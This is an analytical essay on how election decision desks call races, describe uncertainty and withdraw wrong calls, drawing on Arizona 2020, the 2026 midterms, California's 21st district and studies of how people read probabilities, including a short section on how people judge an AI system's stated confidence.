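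Desks with the same data can reach the same threshold together, so the one-minute gap between NBC and ABC isn't proof of imitation. The 2020 election provides better evidence because the desks had different data. By then, Fox and AP were using AP's vote count and its VoteCast survey, while ABC, CBS, NBC and CNN used Edison's count and exit polls. The first and last calls in Arizona that year were nine days apart, whereas five networks had called Florida for Bush within four minutes in 2000.

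### Arizona in 2020

Fox called Arizona for Joe Biden at 11:20 p.m. Eastern time on election night, and AP made the same call at 2:51 a.m. The networks that used Edison's data waited until November 12. Biden won by 10,457 votes out of about 3.4 million, a margin of 0.3 percentage points.

When AP called the state, Biden led by about 130,000 votes with 2.6 million counted. AP thought this was 80 percent of the total, which would leave 650,000 ballots outstanding, and Trump would have needed 60 percent of them to catch up. In fact about 790,000 ballots were outstanding, so he needed just over 58 percent. He won a little under 58 percent. These figures are approximate and ignore minor candidates, but the call would have been wrong if Trump had won one more percentage point of the outstanding vote.

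Arnon Mishkin, who ran Fox's desk, defended the call on air that night. He said that most of the remaining ballots came from Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, and that many were mail ballots. Biden was ahead in the county and among mail voters. AP gave a similar explanation. The desks had assumed that the remaining mail ballots would split like the earlier ones, but voters had returned many of them at the last minute, and these favoured Trump.

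Joe Lenski of Edison told Poynter that Edison's models had predicted the later mail ballots would break hard for Trump, and that the result justified waiting. Fox and AP pointed out that Biden won, as they had said he would. Both sides cited the outcome to support their decisions, but it's weak evidence for either.

Whether a desk made a good decision depends on what the evidence supported when it called the race. A call with a 99.5 percent chance of being right meets the desk's standard even if the projected winner loses. Calling races at 80 percent breaks that standard, although four out of five of those calls will be right.

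Suppose a desk's forecasts of how late ballots will split are typically wrong by 3 points. To be 99.5 percent sure that Trump would win less than 60 percent of the late ballots, the desk would need to expect him to win no more than about 52 percent. If it expected 50 percent or less, as the argument about Maricopa's mail ballots implied, its forecast was at least 7 points too low. Sound methods can produce an error that large, but more likely the desk trusted its assumption about the remaining ballots too much.

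AP's best defence of its Arizona call is that Trump never reached the 60 percent it thought he needed. But AP had underestimated the outstanding vote by roughly 140,000 ballots. VNS had made the same kind of mistake in Florida, although its underestimate was much larger relative to the ballots left. The Arizona call was correct but premature, because it depended on two estimates that turned out to be too favourable to Biden.

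Waiting nine days wasn't necessarily the best decision either. Edison had good reason to wait on election night because of Lenski's models, but that reason weakened as officials counted more ballots. The delay probably did the public little harm, because the networks declared Biden president-elect on November 7 without needing Arizona.

### The pressure on Fox's desk

Trump and other Republicans protested the Arizona call, and many Fox viewers were furious. Two days after the election, Bret Baier, one of the anchors, emailed an executive urging that Fox withdraw the call and put the state back in Trump's column, although Biden was still ahead. Fox could have returned Arizona to "too early to call" if it had decided that its evidence was too weak, but nothing in the count justified awarding the state to Trump.

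Fox kept its Arizona call. In January 2021 it dismissed Chris Stirewalt, a politics editor who had defended the call on air, and said the dismissal was part of a restructuring. Stirewalt attributed it to viewers' anger over the call. Bill Sammon, the managing editor in Washington who oversaw the desk, retired the same month. Mishkin was still leading the desk in 2024.

The reforms of 2001 tried to protect analysts from pressure from competitors on election night, but did not protect them from their own employer and audience in the weeks afterwards. If a network punishes its staff for a correct but unpopular call, they will have a reason to consider viewers' reactions the next time. That can distort a desk's judgement as much as competition with rivals, and can lead it to call too late or too soon.

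Lenski thought mistakes had become more harmful since the 1980s. In 1988, when Lenski was a junior member of the CBS desk, it wrongly called a couple of states for Michael Dukakis. Lenski remembered this as "no big deal" because Dukakis lost the election heavily. Before the 2024 election, Lenski said a desk that had looked for 99.5 percent certainty in 2020 now needed to be "even closer to 100%".

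Desks have also begun to explain themselves more, as CBS promised in 2001. AP counted votes in 7,000 races during the 2022 midterms and published articles on why it could or couldn't yet call the most important ones. Its executive editor, Julie Pace, said in AP's *Unprecedented transparency into race calls* that she hoped this would strengthen public trust. Such explanations also let outsiders check a desk's reasoning later. The calculation for Arizona is possible only because AP had said how many votes it thought officials had counted.

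### The 2026 midterms

AP declared early on the morning after the 2026 election that Democrats had won the House, once it had called 218 individual seats for them, as News From The States' *Democrats win sizable US House majority amid sweep of close races* (2026) reports. By 4 p.m. that day only a handful of races for Senate and governor remained uncalled, according to WDBO's *Which Senate, governors races are still uncalled by The Associated Press* (2026). A week after the election, more than a dozen House races were still open, most of them with margins under one percentage point. Three of the late calls were:

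| Race | AP's call | Days after the election | Winner's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mississippi Senate | November 11 | 8 | About 2,600 the day before |
| Alaska Senate | November 17 | 14 | 12,458 |
| Minnesota's 1st congressional district | December 3 | 30 | 317 |

In Mississippi, AP had trouble finding out how many votes were left. The state has no central system for reporting results, so AP's staff contacted all 82 counties directly. AP reported that week that officials had processed about 14,200 provisional ballots, cast by voters whose eligibility needed checking, and had accepted around 80 percent. Another 2,700 mail ballots had not come back. If none of these ballots had been counted yet, and every mail ballot arrived, the Republican needed about 59 percent of them. AP made its call the day after the deadline for mail ballots to arrive.

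In Alaska, Mary Peltola led by about 2,500 votes after a week, with an estimated 76 percent of the vote counted. Dan Sullivan, the Republican senator, needed less than 52 percent of the remaining votes to catch up. A week later, with 99 percent counted, Peltola led by 12,458 votes (Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*).

AP called the race that night, before Alaska had finished counting. The state uses ranked-choice voting, in which officials transfer the votes of eliminated candidates if nobody has a majority. Peltola had 50.1 percent, so a few hundred votes could have sent the race to further rounds. Even then, Sullivan would have needed about 92 percent of the transferred and outstanding votes combined to win. That was theoretically possible, but AP could reasonably rule it out.

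People were also betting on when AP would call Alaska, according to a Newsweek story linked in *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate race* (Hanson, 2026). Such bets give outsiders a financial interest in the timing of a desk's call as well as in the result, so a desk now has another reason to keep its deliberations private.

AP waited for a recount in a Minnesota House race, where the Democrat, Jake Johnson, led by 324 votes. That was only slightly more than 261 votes, the largest lead that a statewide recount had overturned between 2000 and 2020. Officials counted more than 325,000 ballots by hand, and Johnson's lead shrank by seven votes, to 317 (Commander, 2026, *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*). Only two House races then remained uncalled, both Louisiana runoffs set for December 12.

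AP and the major networks don't appear to have withdrawn any calls in the month after the election. But a desk can't include ballots in its estimate of the outstanding vote if election officials don't know they exist. *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats* (Skinner, 2026) mentions an Ohio state legislative race in which newly discovered ballots reversed the result.

### Has the error rate fallen?

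Published error rates can't show whether the changes worked, because errors were already rare. VNS's editorial director counted six errors in about 2,000 calls made with the models that failed in Florida, a rate of 0.3 percent. At that rate, a desk would have about a 70 percent chance of calling 120 races without a mistake, so the clean record in 2004 is roughly what one would expect if nothing had improved. Many of the 120 races were also easy, since the pool projected 74 of its winners as soon as the polls closed.

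AP's published error rates are lower than VNS's. They were below 0.1 percent for recent general elections and the 2024 primaries, but they cover different races from VNS's, including thousands of minor ones. The Arizona call also wouldn't count as an error in AP's rates, because a premature call counts as a success if it turns out to be right.

The case for the reforms therefore rests more on how the desks behaved. In 2004 they waited for real votes when the exit polls were misleading. In 2026 AP left close races open for days or weeks and called them when deadlines, new returns or a recount had removed most of the doubt. Arizona shows that a desk could still misjudge the ballots it hadn't seen.

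### One vote count for all the major networks

The networks have retreated from one reform. Between 2018 and 2024 they could compare two large vote counts, because AP supplied Fox and Edison supplied the other four networks. Since the October 2025 agreement, all five have used AP's count. They also share a voter survey, which SSRS supplied to AP and the five networks for the 2025 elections.

The desks have good reasons to share vote counts. Two networks of reporters cost far more than one, and local offices have limited staff to answer the phone. Viewers no longer see different totals on different channels, which can look suspicious even when one count is just more up to date. AP's David Scott told TheWrap that voters needed "one source of accurate and trusted results" when misinformation was common. Sharing also lets the desks spend more on analysis, and because they still use separate models,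 NBC may avoid the mistake if Fox misjudges the remaining mail ballots in a state.

However, separate models can't protect the desks from a wrong number in the count they all use. Suppose one race in 1,000 has a serious error in AP's total that AP doesn't catch in time. All five desks would have the same wrong number in that race. If a second organisation counted the votes independently and made such errors equally often, both would be wrong in the same race only about once in a million races. Comparing the two totals would therefore usually reveal an error.

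This calculation overstates the protection, because both organisations depend on the same election officials. A typing error like the extra digit in Duval County would affect only one count, but a faulty memory card like the one in Volusia County can affect both. Even then, a second count can help if it is more up to date elsewhere, as AP's was in 2000.

Some independent checks remain. The New York Times examines precinct-level data in competitive races, and Decision Desk HQ collects its own vote count. Decision Desk HQ has withdrawn two calls since 2025, however, and Singh reports that about 80 percent of the votes in its count come from official election websites, which any network could also consult.

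The desks are also less independent of AP than their separate models suggest. ABC has its own decision desk, but ABC News' *Democrat Colom flips Mississippi Senate seat* (2026) attributes the projection to AP. Repeating AP's call adds no second opinion, and running a separate model on AP's count adds one only about how to interpret the count. Before calling a close race, an analyst could compare AP's total with Decision Desk HQ's and with the websites of the largest counties still reporting. That would take a few minutes. The wrong totals from Volusia County had been in the VNS system for about that long when Fox called Florida for Bush.

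## How is confidence put into words, and what do people hear?

A desk that isn't ready to call a race still has to describe it on air, so the networks and AP use a few stock phrases. Each phrase has a definition that viewers rarely see, and NBC and AP define some of them differently.

### What the labels mean

NBC's definitions are from 2020, as NBC Boston printed them. AP's are from the same year, as The Christian Science Monitor printed them, except for "winner," which comes from AP's current rules.

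| Label | NBC News | AP |
|---|---|---|
| Too early to call | One candidate may be well ahead, but the desk hasn't met its statistical standard. Or there isn't enough data to determine the margin. | AP doesn't have enough data to make a call. |
| Too close to call | The desk is statistically confident that the final margin will be under 5 points. | Officials have counted everything except provisional and late-arriving absentee ballots, and there is no clear winner. |
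| Projected winner | The desk forecasts that the candidate will win. | Not used |
| Apparent winner | The desk has projected a winner, but the outcome may depend on a recount or on confirming the reported results. | Not used |
| Winner | The desk has projected the winner of a US House race. | The trailing candidates have no path to victory. |

"Too early to call" means that evidence is missing, however much time has passed. PBS News could still describe more than a dozen races that way a week after the 2026 midterms. "Too close to call" is a finding about the race itself, so a desk needs evidence before using it. For this reason, AP has treated "too close to call" as a formal declaration since 2019, while "too early to call" is an informal description.

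NBC used to define "too close to call" more loosely. In an older guide, *How we call the midterm races on election night*, the term meant that the numbers were too close for analysts to make a call. It described the analysts' difficulty without implying anything about the final margin.

The same words can mean different things at different news organizations. Suppose officials have counted half the votes in a state, and NBC is confident that the final margin will be about 2 points. NBC can describe the race as "too close to call" immediately, and might declare a winner a few hours later, since a 2-point lead can be safe once most votes are in. AP would say "too early", because it doesn't normally use "too close" while officials are still counting, as OPB's *The AP has called winners in elections for more than 170 years* (2024) explains. AP's "too close" usually means a recount or a wait for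 the last few ballots.

The label "apparent winner" fits awkwardly with NBC's 99.5 percent threshold, since a desk that sure of the result has already decided that a recount is very unlikely to change it. The label is still useful because it conveys the remaining risk that a recount could reverse the result, which "likely winner" would not.

"Projected winner" has also become harder to tell apart from AP's declarations. NBC News' *How election data is collected* defines projecting a winner as being certain of the outcome because the trailing candidates cannot catch the leader. AP defines a call similarly.

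### Two races at 70 percent

A single percentage can't replace these labels, because races in very different conditions can have the same one. Imagine two states where the Democrat has about a 70 percent chance of winning:

| | Early state | Late state |
|---|---|---|
| Votes counted | 5% | All but some provisional ballots |
| Estimated Democratic lead | 6 points | 0.05 points |
| Typical error of the estimate | 11 points | 0.1 points |
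| Chance that the Democrat wins | About 70% | About 70% |
| Label | Too early to call | Too close to call |

The chance is the same in both states because each lead is about half the typical error. But in the early state, the next few hours of counting could raise the Democrat's chance to 95 percent or lower it to 20, and a landslide is still possible. In the late state, the chance will barely move until officials rule on the provisional ballots or finish a recount. Viewers can tell from the labels whether to wait for more returns or for a legal process.

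The labels also leave a lot out. NBC's definition of "too early" covers both a race with no data and a race in which the leader has a 99 percent chance of winning.

Some forecasters try to combine words and numbers by publishing a probability range for each word. *Election Night 2026* (Morris, 2026), a live forecast of the midterms, rated a race a "toss-up" if the leader's chance of winning was below 60 percent, "lean" from 60 to 74, "likely" from 75 to 97 and "safe" from 98. This makes the words checkable, but the ranges are wide. A "likely" winner could have anywhere from a 3 to a 25 percent chance of losing. Even a "safe" race might not meet NBC's threshold for a call.

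### How the qualifiers disappeared in 2000

Careful labels help only if broadcasters use them. In *Diminishing Returns*, Patterson (2003) compared 870 segments from the 1968 and 2000 election-night broadcasts on ABC, CBS and NBC, all shown between 7 and 11 p.m. In 1968 nearly every exit-poll result came with a reminder that it was a projection and not an actual count. In 2000 a fifth of them had no such reminder, and many of the reminders were only the phrase "we project the winner to be". Reminders were needed more in 2000, because exit polls supplied more than 95 percent of the results, up from about two thirds in 1968.

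The CBS broadcasts show how the style changed. In 1968 Dan Rather spent nearly three minutes on the Midwest. With 19 percent of the Illinois vote counted, he said CBS couldn't even name a leader there. He explained that Hubert Humphrey was winning six in ten Chicago votes, but John Kennedy had done better in 1960 and still carried the state by fewer than 9,000 votes. In 2000 Rather, by then the anchor, opened the broadcast with "Bush gets South Carolina, Gore gets Vermont".

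*The Voter News Service and the 2000 Election Night Calls* similarly criticizes the networks' language that night. It says they hid their common supplier and didn't adequately explain how they made their calls or how limited their models were in a close election. Viewers therefore had little reason to suspect that the evidence was thin.

### AP's refusal of a middle category

AP has no label for a probable winner. If its race callers can't say definitively that a candidate has won, AP writes in its rules, "we do not engage in speculation." When a candidate claims victory or concedes before AP has called the race, AP reports that, adds that it hasn't declared a winner, and explains why the race is too early or too close to call.

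The 2000 broadcasts are good evidence for this policy. Anchors dropped the word "projected" under time pressure, and they would probably drop "likely" too. AP also sells its calls to other outlets and can't control whether they keep a qualifier. A plain yes or no is harder to distort, and outsiders can easily check whether it was right.

AP tries to fill the gap by publishing explanations of individual races. In 2022, for example, it explained how it knew which party had won the Senate and the House. Its executive editor, Julie Pace, told Poynter (2024) that AP's biggest change for the 2024 election was publishing more and longer explanations. The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal followed with articles about how they would make their own calls.

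An explanation can include what a label or a percentage leaves out, such as which counties have yet to report and how they usually vote, but people have to find it and read it. Anyone who only glances at AP's results page sees the raw vote totals and no call, and may assume that whoever is ahead is on track to win.

### The case for the needle

In 2016 the New York Times introduced a different answer to that problem, a dial called the needle that shows each candidate's estimated chance of winning as officials count the votes. Its model starts with an expected result for every county or precinct, based on polls, past results and demographics. If a candidate does better than expected in one county, the model raises that candidate's expected result in similar counties that haven't reported. Wilson Andrews, who has led the paper's election results operation since 2016, described this process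 in the Reuters Institute's *Moving the needle* (2024).

The best argument for the needle is that people will watch the count anyway, and the early count is often misleading. A Times spokesman told Poynter that the needle's purpose was to put early results in context. When AP says nothing about a race, readers can still draw their own conclusions from an unrepresentative 20 percent of the vote.

The needle can also be informative hours before a call. At 10 p.m. on election night in 2024, it estimated that Donald Trump would win about 285 electoral votes, according to NDTV. He needed 270, and news organisations had so far called states worth 198 for him. AP called the presidency at 5:34 the next morning. In 2016, the needle also pointed to a Trump victory long before AP declared one.

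Those are two successes among many forecasts, and other live models have misled people. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) describes a case from election night in 2018, when Democrats won the House. At about 8:15 p.m., FiveThirtyEight's live forecast gave Republicans a 60 percent chance of keeping the House, because the model had made biased inferences from partial counts. Odds on a Republican victory rose above 50 percent on the betting site PredictIt. Yields on US government bonds briefly rose by 2 to 4 hundredths of a percentage point, which financial experts linked to the forecast. FiveThirtyEight then changed its model to wait for race calls, so the continuous forecast then relied on the decision desks.

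Competing election needles can also disagree. The Week's *The New York Times and Fox News election needles* describes a night when the two needles gave very different impressions of the same states. Nate Cohn, the Times's chief political analyst, suggested that one state might be biasing the paper's estimate for another, because a single model covered all three states.

The New York Times election forecast dial misled some viewers in 2016. It trembled constantly, as if new votes were arriving, but the movement was artificial, according to *New york times election forecast jitter needle* (2016). Trembling might be a reasonable way to suggest uncertainty, but viewers who don't know it is artificial will mistake it for data.

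The New York Times doesn't use its needle to call races. It turns the needle on only when it has enough data, and in 2020 it ran needles for just three states. Keeping the needle separate from calls is sensible, since a candidate may concede because of a call, whereas a live probability is mainly for people following the count. The separation fails if readers treat a high probability as a call. *What Is the Needle?* (The New York Times, 2018) had to point out that "Ninety percent means nine out of 10."

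### How people read a percentage

Westwood and colleagues tested how people understand these numbers. They showed 4,151 members of a Pew Research Center survey panel a forecast for an invented Senate race. Some people saw the candidate's expected share of the vote, some saw the candidate's chance of winning, and others saw both. The researchers then asked everyone to estimate the vote share and the chance of winning. The results for the strongest forecast were:

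| What people saw | Vote share they expected | Chance of winning they estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

The researchers calculated the vote share and the chance of winning from the same simulated polls, but people who saw the 87 percent chance expected a landslide. Some of them seem to have confused the two measures. Among people who saw only the chance of winning, 8.6 percent gave a vote share within one point of that number. Across the whole experiment, 38 percent gave the same figure for both.

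The candidate's stated 87 percent chance of winning led people to expect too large a win, but they also underestimated the chance itself. They put it at 70 percent on average, even though they had just read the figure. They may have been sceptical of forecasts after 2016, when many gave Hillary Clinton more than a 90 percent chance.

The two versions weren't exactly equivalent. Half of the people who saw only a vote share also saw a margin of error of 2 points. Taken literally, a 55 percent share with that margin means the leader is almost certain to win. The researchers based the margin of error on the average of 20 simulated polls, but the 87 percent on the much wider spread between individual polls. People who read "55 percent, plus or minus 2" therefore underestimated the leader's chances by even more than the table suggests. The mismatch doesn't explain why people took an 87 percent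 chance to mean a landslide.

A second experiment tested whether forecasts change behaviour. In each of five rounds, 1,171 people joined one of two teams and could pay $1 to vote for it. They won $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding, they saw a forecast of the vote share and of each team's chance of winning. When one team's chance was 70 percent instead of 50, voting fell by 3.4 percentage points, and at 90 percent it fell by 6.9 points. Changes in the forecast vote share had no detectable effect.

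This game used real money, but it left out the sense of duty that brings many people to the polls. In the invented Senate race, about 93 percent of people said they would vote, whichever forecast they saw. Evidence from real elections is mixed. Patterson found no firm evidence that network projections systematically affect turnout, and attributed the 1980 drop in West Coast turnout to Jimmy Carter's decision to concede before polls closed there. Westwood and colleagues cite research on French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 points lower when people voted after exit polls were released. The size of the effect probably depends on how many people have yet to vote when the news arrives.

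For a decision desk, the misreading matters more than any effect on turnout, because desks don't call a state until its polls close. An estimated margin seems less likely than a percentage chance of winning to make a close race sound like a landslide. But it also makes a strong favourite sound like a narrow one. People who read that a candidate would get "55 percent" of the vote thought the race was nearly even.

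### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

News organisations sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear that stating it will make them look unreliable. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that tested whether this happens, with 5,780 people in total. One experiment ran on the BBC News website. People saw a figure on a subject such as immigration or global warming, either alone, with a numerical range, or with a verbal statement that it was uncertain.

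People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* points out that people should lose some confidence in an uncertain number. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, found much the same in an international survey of 10,519 people, where giving a numerical range for Covid-19 statistics slightly reduced trust in the figure but not in its source.

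Van der Bles and colleagues asked whether people noticed the uncertainty and still trusted the source. In the invented Senate race, Westwood and colleagues asked people to use the uncertainty to judge who would win, which is much harder, and showing a margin of error made no difference to their judgements. The two results are compatible because people can understand that a number is uncertain without being able to work out what follows from it.

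It isn't clear how far the reassuring results apply to election night. Few people have as personal a stake in an immigration estimate as in their candidate's defeat. Stating a range is also different from declining to name a winner for a week.

### Does waiting cost trust?

Lockhart, Gaudette and colleagues (2024), in *Voters distrust delayed election results, but a prebunking message inoculates against distrust*, tested the effect of a slow call. In spring 2023 they gave nearly 10,000 Americans a short description of Arizona's 2022 election for governor. Half also read that news organisations hadn't called the race until six days after the election, which was true. Before this, half of each group had watched a 40-second video in which Arizona's election office explained why accurate results take time. The researchers then asked how much people trusted Arizona's election results. These percentages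 trusted them "some" or "a lot":

| | Not told about the delay | Told about the delay |
|---|---|---|
| No video | 66.7% | 60.2% |
| Video | 69.1% | 64.1% |

Mentioning the delay reduced trust by 6.5 points, although the text didn't suggest fraud. Trust fell 9.6 points among Republicans and 3.6 among Democrats. Lockhart and colleagues write in their abstract that the video "more than makes up for" the lost trust, but by their own figures it recovered only 3.9 of the 6.5 points.

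The race was real, but people answered months later, and most of them lived in other states. They also saw the video minutes before the question, so the experiment can't show whether an explanation in October would still help in November. Still, the result suggests that waiting does harm beyond making people impatient. Patterson found no sign that viewers punish a network for holding back a call. Both findings can be true if people blame the election rather than the broadcaster, and American attitudes to slow counts have also changed a lot since 2003.

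An explanation may work better without a warning about false claims. Dartmouth's *Public Trust in Elections Increases With Clear Facts* describes a study after the 2022 midterms in which researchers gave Americans advance information about elections. The information raised their confidence and reduced their belief in fraud, but only when the researchers left out a warning that people might encounter false claims. On the morning of the 2026 midterms, CBS News explained why some calls would be slow in *Why some 2026 races won't be decided on election night* (2026). The article also said that some candidates might call the delays fraud, so it resembled the version that didn't work. A headline like this one might do more good without its second half, "and why that doesn't mean foul play".

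### How people read an AI system's confidence

People face a similar problem when an AI system answers a question, except that the system usually has no published definitions for its hedges. In 2025 the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people a language model's answers and explanations for multiple-choice and short-answer questions, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

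The researchers then changed the explanations so that the wording matched the model's internal confidence. People's estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models are now old, but people may still mistake length for reliability. That is also a reason to be cautious about AP's explanations, which readers could trust just because they are detailed. The explanations are more useful when they include figures that outsiders can check, such as AP's estimate of the outstanding vote.

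The wording of a hedge matters too. In 2024 Sunnie Kim and colleagues asked 404 people medical questions and gave some of them answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the system less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant.

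A loss of trust after a verbal hedge looked like a drawback in the studies of news, but here it helped, because people had been trusting wrong answers. A hedge is useful only if the system uses it more often when it is likely to be wrong, which depends on whether its internal confidence is accurate. If it hedges every answer, people can't tell which ones to doubt.

"I'm not sure" also doesn't separate "too early" from "too close", as desks do. An assistant that hasn't asked about a fever could say that it can't tell muscle strain from meningitis without knowing whether the person has one. If it has all the relevant facts and they still fit two explanations equally well, it could say that instead. The person would then know whether to supply a missing fact or seek a test that the assistant can't perform. None of these experiments tested that distinction, with either AI answers or the desks'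 own labels.

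## How should a wrong conclusion be withdrawn?

A retraction publicly withdraws an announced conclusion, but it isn't always an admission that the conclusion was false. A decision desk may retract a call because the evidence no longer supports it, without knowing whether the other candidate won.

CBS withdrew four calls on election night in 2000: two in Florida, one for Al Gore in New Mexico, and one for Maria Cantwell in Washington's Senate race. CBS decided that it had called New Mexico and Washington too early, although Gore did win New Mexico, by 366 votes, and Cantwell won her race. CBS News was right to accept responsibility for all four calls in its review, including the two that proved correct.

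A call can also lose its support while the vote count stays the same. In 2018 AP called North Carolina's 9th congressional district for the Republican, Mark Harris. Roll Call's *AP Retracts Call for Republican in North Carolina’s 9th District* (2018) reports that AP withdrew the call three weeks later, when officials were investigating allegations of fraud and had delayed certifying the result. Harris still led by fewer than 1,000 votes. The state eventually ordered a new election, so the call was never shown to be right or wrong.

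The number of withdrawn calls is therefore not the same as the number of wrong calls. AP's David Scott told the Los Angeles Times that AP withdrew about two dozen of its 7,000 calls in the 2018 season, roughly one in 300, mostly because counties had added up votes incorrectly.

### What should trigger a withdrawal?

After calling a race, AP can keep asking whether the trailing candidates can catch the leader, as it did before the call. Once it finds that they might, the call no longer has a basis, even if the leader will probably still win. Because a call requires near certainty about the winner, a desk can withdraw one without being nearly certain that it was wrong.

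The answer can change when a total is corrected, when late ballots split differently from the forecast, or when the desk finds that more ballots are outstanding than it thought. In November 2024 AP called a Montana legislative race for the Republican, Marty Malone, after misjudging how many votes remained. FOX41 Yakima's *AP withdraws winner declaration in Montana House District 57 race* reports that AP withdrew the call the following week, when the Democrat led by 20 votes out of more than 7,500.

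A desk shouldn't withdraw a call just because a campaign complains or a rival desk changes its mind. The Associated Press applies this rule to making calls. It doesn't debate with candidates, and it doesn't base its calls on those of other organisations. The rule makes just as much sense for withdrawals, but if a rival explains that thousands of ballots remain in a particular county, the desk should check, because that is a fact about the count.

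### When confidence falls from 99.5 to 90 percent

Suppose a desk calls a race when it is 99.5 percent confident, and later returns reduce its confidence to 90 percent. The leader is still a strong favourite, but the chance that the call is wrong has risen from one in 200 to one in ten.

The cost formula from earlier shows what this does to the value of the call. If a wrong call is 199 times as bad as a correct one is good (*L* = 199*B*), leaving the call in place is worth

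0.90*B* − 0.10 × 199*B* = −19*B*

Silence would be worth nothing, so the call now does more harm than good on average. But withdrawing it also has a cost, *W*, because it confuses the audience and makes the desk look unreliable. If withdrawing prevents all the harm of a wrong call, the desk should do it when

*p* < (*L* − *W*)/(*L* + *B*)

| Cost of withdrawing, as a multiple of *B* | Withdraw when confidence falls below |
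|---|---|
| 0 | 99.5% |
| 5 | 97% |
| 10 | 94.5% |
| 19 | 90% |

It is sensible to set the threshold for withdrawing a call somewhat below the threshold for making one. Otherwise a desk might call a race at 99.5 percent, withdraw the call at 99.4 and make it again ten minutes later. But if the probability has fallen to 90 percent, keeping the call is justified only if *W* is very high.

If a desk withdraws calls when its confidence falls to 90 percent, most of the withdrawn calls will turn out to be right. A well-calibrated desk that makes 200 calls at exactly 99.5 percent confidence should expect one to be wrong. Its confidence in that call will pass through 90 percent on the way to zero, provided it falls in small steps. But nine in ten calls that fall to 90 percent should be correct, so the desk should expect to withdraw about ten of the 200, including nine correct ones. If an editor treats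 those nine withdrawals as overreactions, the desk will learn to hold on to bad calls.

The desk can also use this to check its calibration without waiting for rare errors. If its confidence later falls to 90 percent on far more than one in 20 of the calls it made at the threshold, it was overconfident when it made them.

By this check, Decision Desk HQ's stated confidence looks too high. The firm says it requires more than 99.9999 percent confidence, but it has retracted four projections in federal or statewide races. At that level, only about one call in 100,000 should ever fall to 90 percent confidence, so four retractions would be normal for a firm that had made 400,000 calls. There have been far fewer such races since the firm was founded. Its figure presumably leaves out much of the total error, as the VNS screens did in 2000.

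### California's 21st district

A call can prove wrong gradually, as more ballots are counted. At 10:59 p.m. Pacific time on election night in 2018, AP called California's 21st congressional district for the Republican David Valadao. It withdrew the call when late ballots put TJ Cox ahead.

California had usually counted about 25 percent of its ballots after election day, and close to 30 percent in 2016. In 2018 it counted 41 percent of them then, and the share in this district was 40.5 percent. A rough calculation shows how much that mattered. Valadao's lead the next day was about 4,900 votes, or 8 percent, which implies that officials had counted some 61,000 ballots:

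| Share counted after election day | Outstanding ballots | Cox's required share |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20,000 | 62% |
| 30% | 26,000 | 59% |
| 40.5% | 42,000 | 56% |

Cox eventually won by 862 votes, according to KQED's *A Close Race for Central Valley Congressional Seat*, so he must have received about 57 percent of the late ballots. That share would not have been enough if the count had followed the pattern of earlier years. Scott said the late vote was also "very different" from the election-day vote, and that AP would consider changing how it analysed California.

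By November 21 Valadao's lead had shrunk to just over 400 votes. 270toWin's *GOP Wins GA-7, While CA-21 is now Too Close to Call* (2018) reported that Decision Desk HQ withdrew its own call that day and pointed out that thousands of ballots remained in areas favouring Cox. If 5,000 were left, Cox needed only 54 percent of them, a smaller share than he had been getting.

AP kept its call for five more days and withdrew it on November 26, only after a new batch of results put Cox in the lead. Nate Silver, then editor of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, wrote that AP should have withdrawn the call two weeks earlier and accused it of protecting itself at the expense of accuracy, according to the Washington Examiner (2018).

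Silver is guessing at AP's motive, and the right date for the withdrawal is debatable. But AP should have withdrawn the call by November 21 at the latest, because by then nobody could say that Cox had no path to victory. AP seems to have waited until the candidate it had declared the winner was behind, which is a much higher bar than its own question implies.

Cox missed the orientation for new members of Congress because he appeared to have lost. Two candidates who attended later lost their races, according to Roll Call's *Democrats Poised to Flip Another California Seat as AP Retracts Call* (2018).

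Other withdrawals have come much faster. In a Democratic primary for New Jersey's 11th district, Decision Desk HQ projected that Tom Malinowski would win, then withdrew the call within hours. Mediaite's *Decision Desk HQ RETRACTS New Jersey Democratic Primary Call as Race Tightens* reports that Analilia Mejia had by then moved ahead by fewer than 500 votes, with about 95 percent reported.

### Reaching everyone who repeated the call

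A desk's call spreads to other outlets within minutes, so the withdrawal has to reach the same outlets. AP removes the declaration from its data feed and publishes a story alerting customers and the public. The feed can correct a results map automatically, but someone has to notice the story and fix every article that named the winner. In its California notice, AP explained that it had declared Valadao the winner and that Cox had since taken the lead, and added that "No new call will be made until the results are certified" (Salon, *AP retracts election-night call in California as yet another Democrat pulls ahead*, 2018).

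The online political encyclopedia Ballotpedia projects a winner for president, Congress or governor only when Decision Desk HQ and The New York Times agree. If either reverses its call, Ballotpedia "uncalls" the race until they agree again, according to its *How we decide when to call an election*. Under this rule, Decision Desk HQ's withdrawal in California would have been enough on its own to uncall the race, five days before AP acted.

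The rule works because Ballotpedia records whose call it is relying on. An outlet that writes "Valadao has won" without recording a source has no way to tell that a retraction affects that sentence. Decision Desk HQ says it retracts calls through the same channels it used to announce them, which helps, but people who saw the original call may still miss the retraction.

### Do people stop believing a corrected claim?

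Even people who see a correction may go on using the original claim. In 1994 the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave people short reports about a warehouse fire. One report said a closet had contained paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said the closet had been empty. People who remembered the correction still blamed the paint and gas when they answered questions about the fire. They did this much less when the correction also supplied another cause, such as arson.

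In 2020, Nathan Walter and Riki Tukachinsky pooled 32 studies with 6,527 people and found that corrections removed most of a false claim's influence but not quite all. Corrections worked less well if the claim had come from a credible source, if people had heard it repeatedly, or if the correction came late. All three were true of the call for Valadao. But corrections worked better when they came from the source of the mistake, which is a good reason for a desk to announce its own withdrawals.

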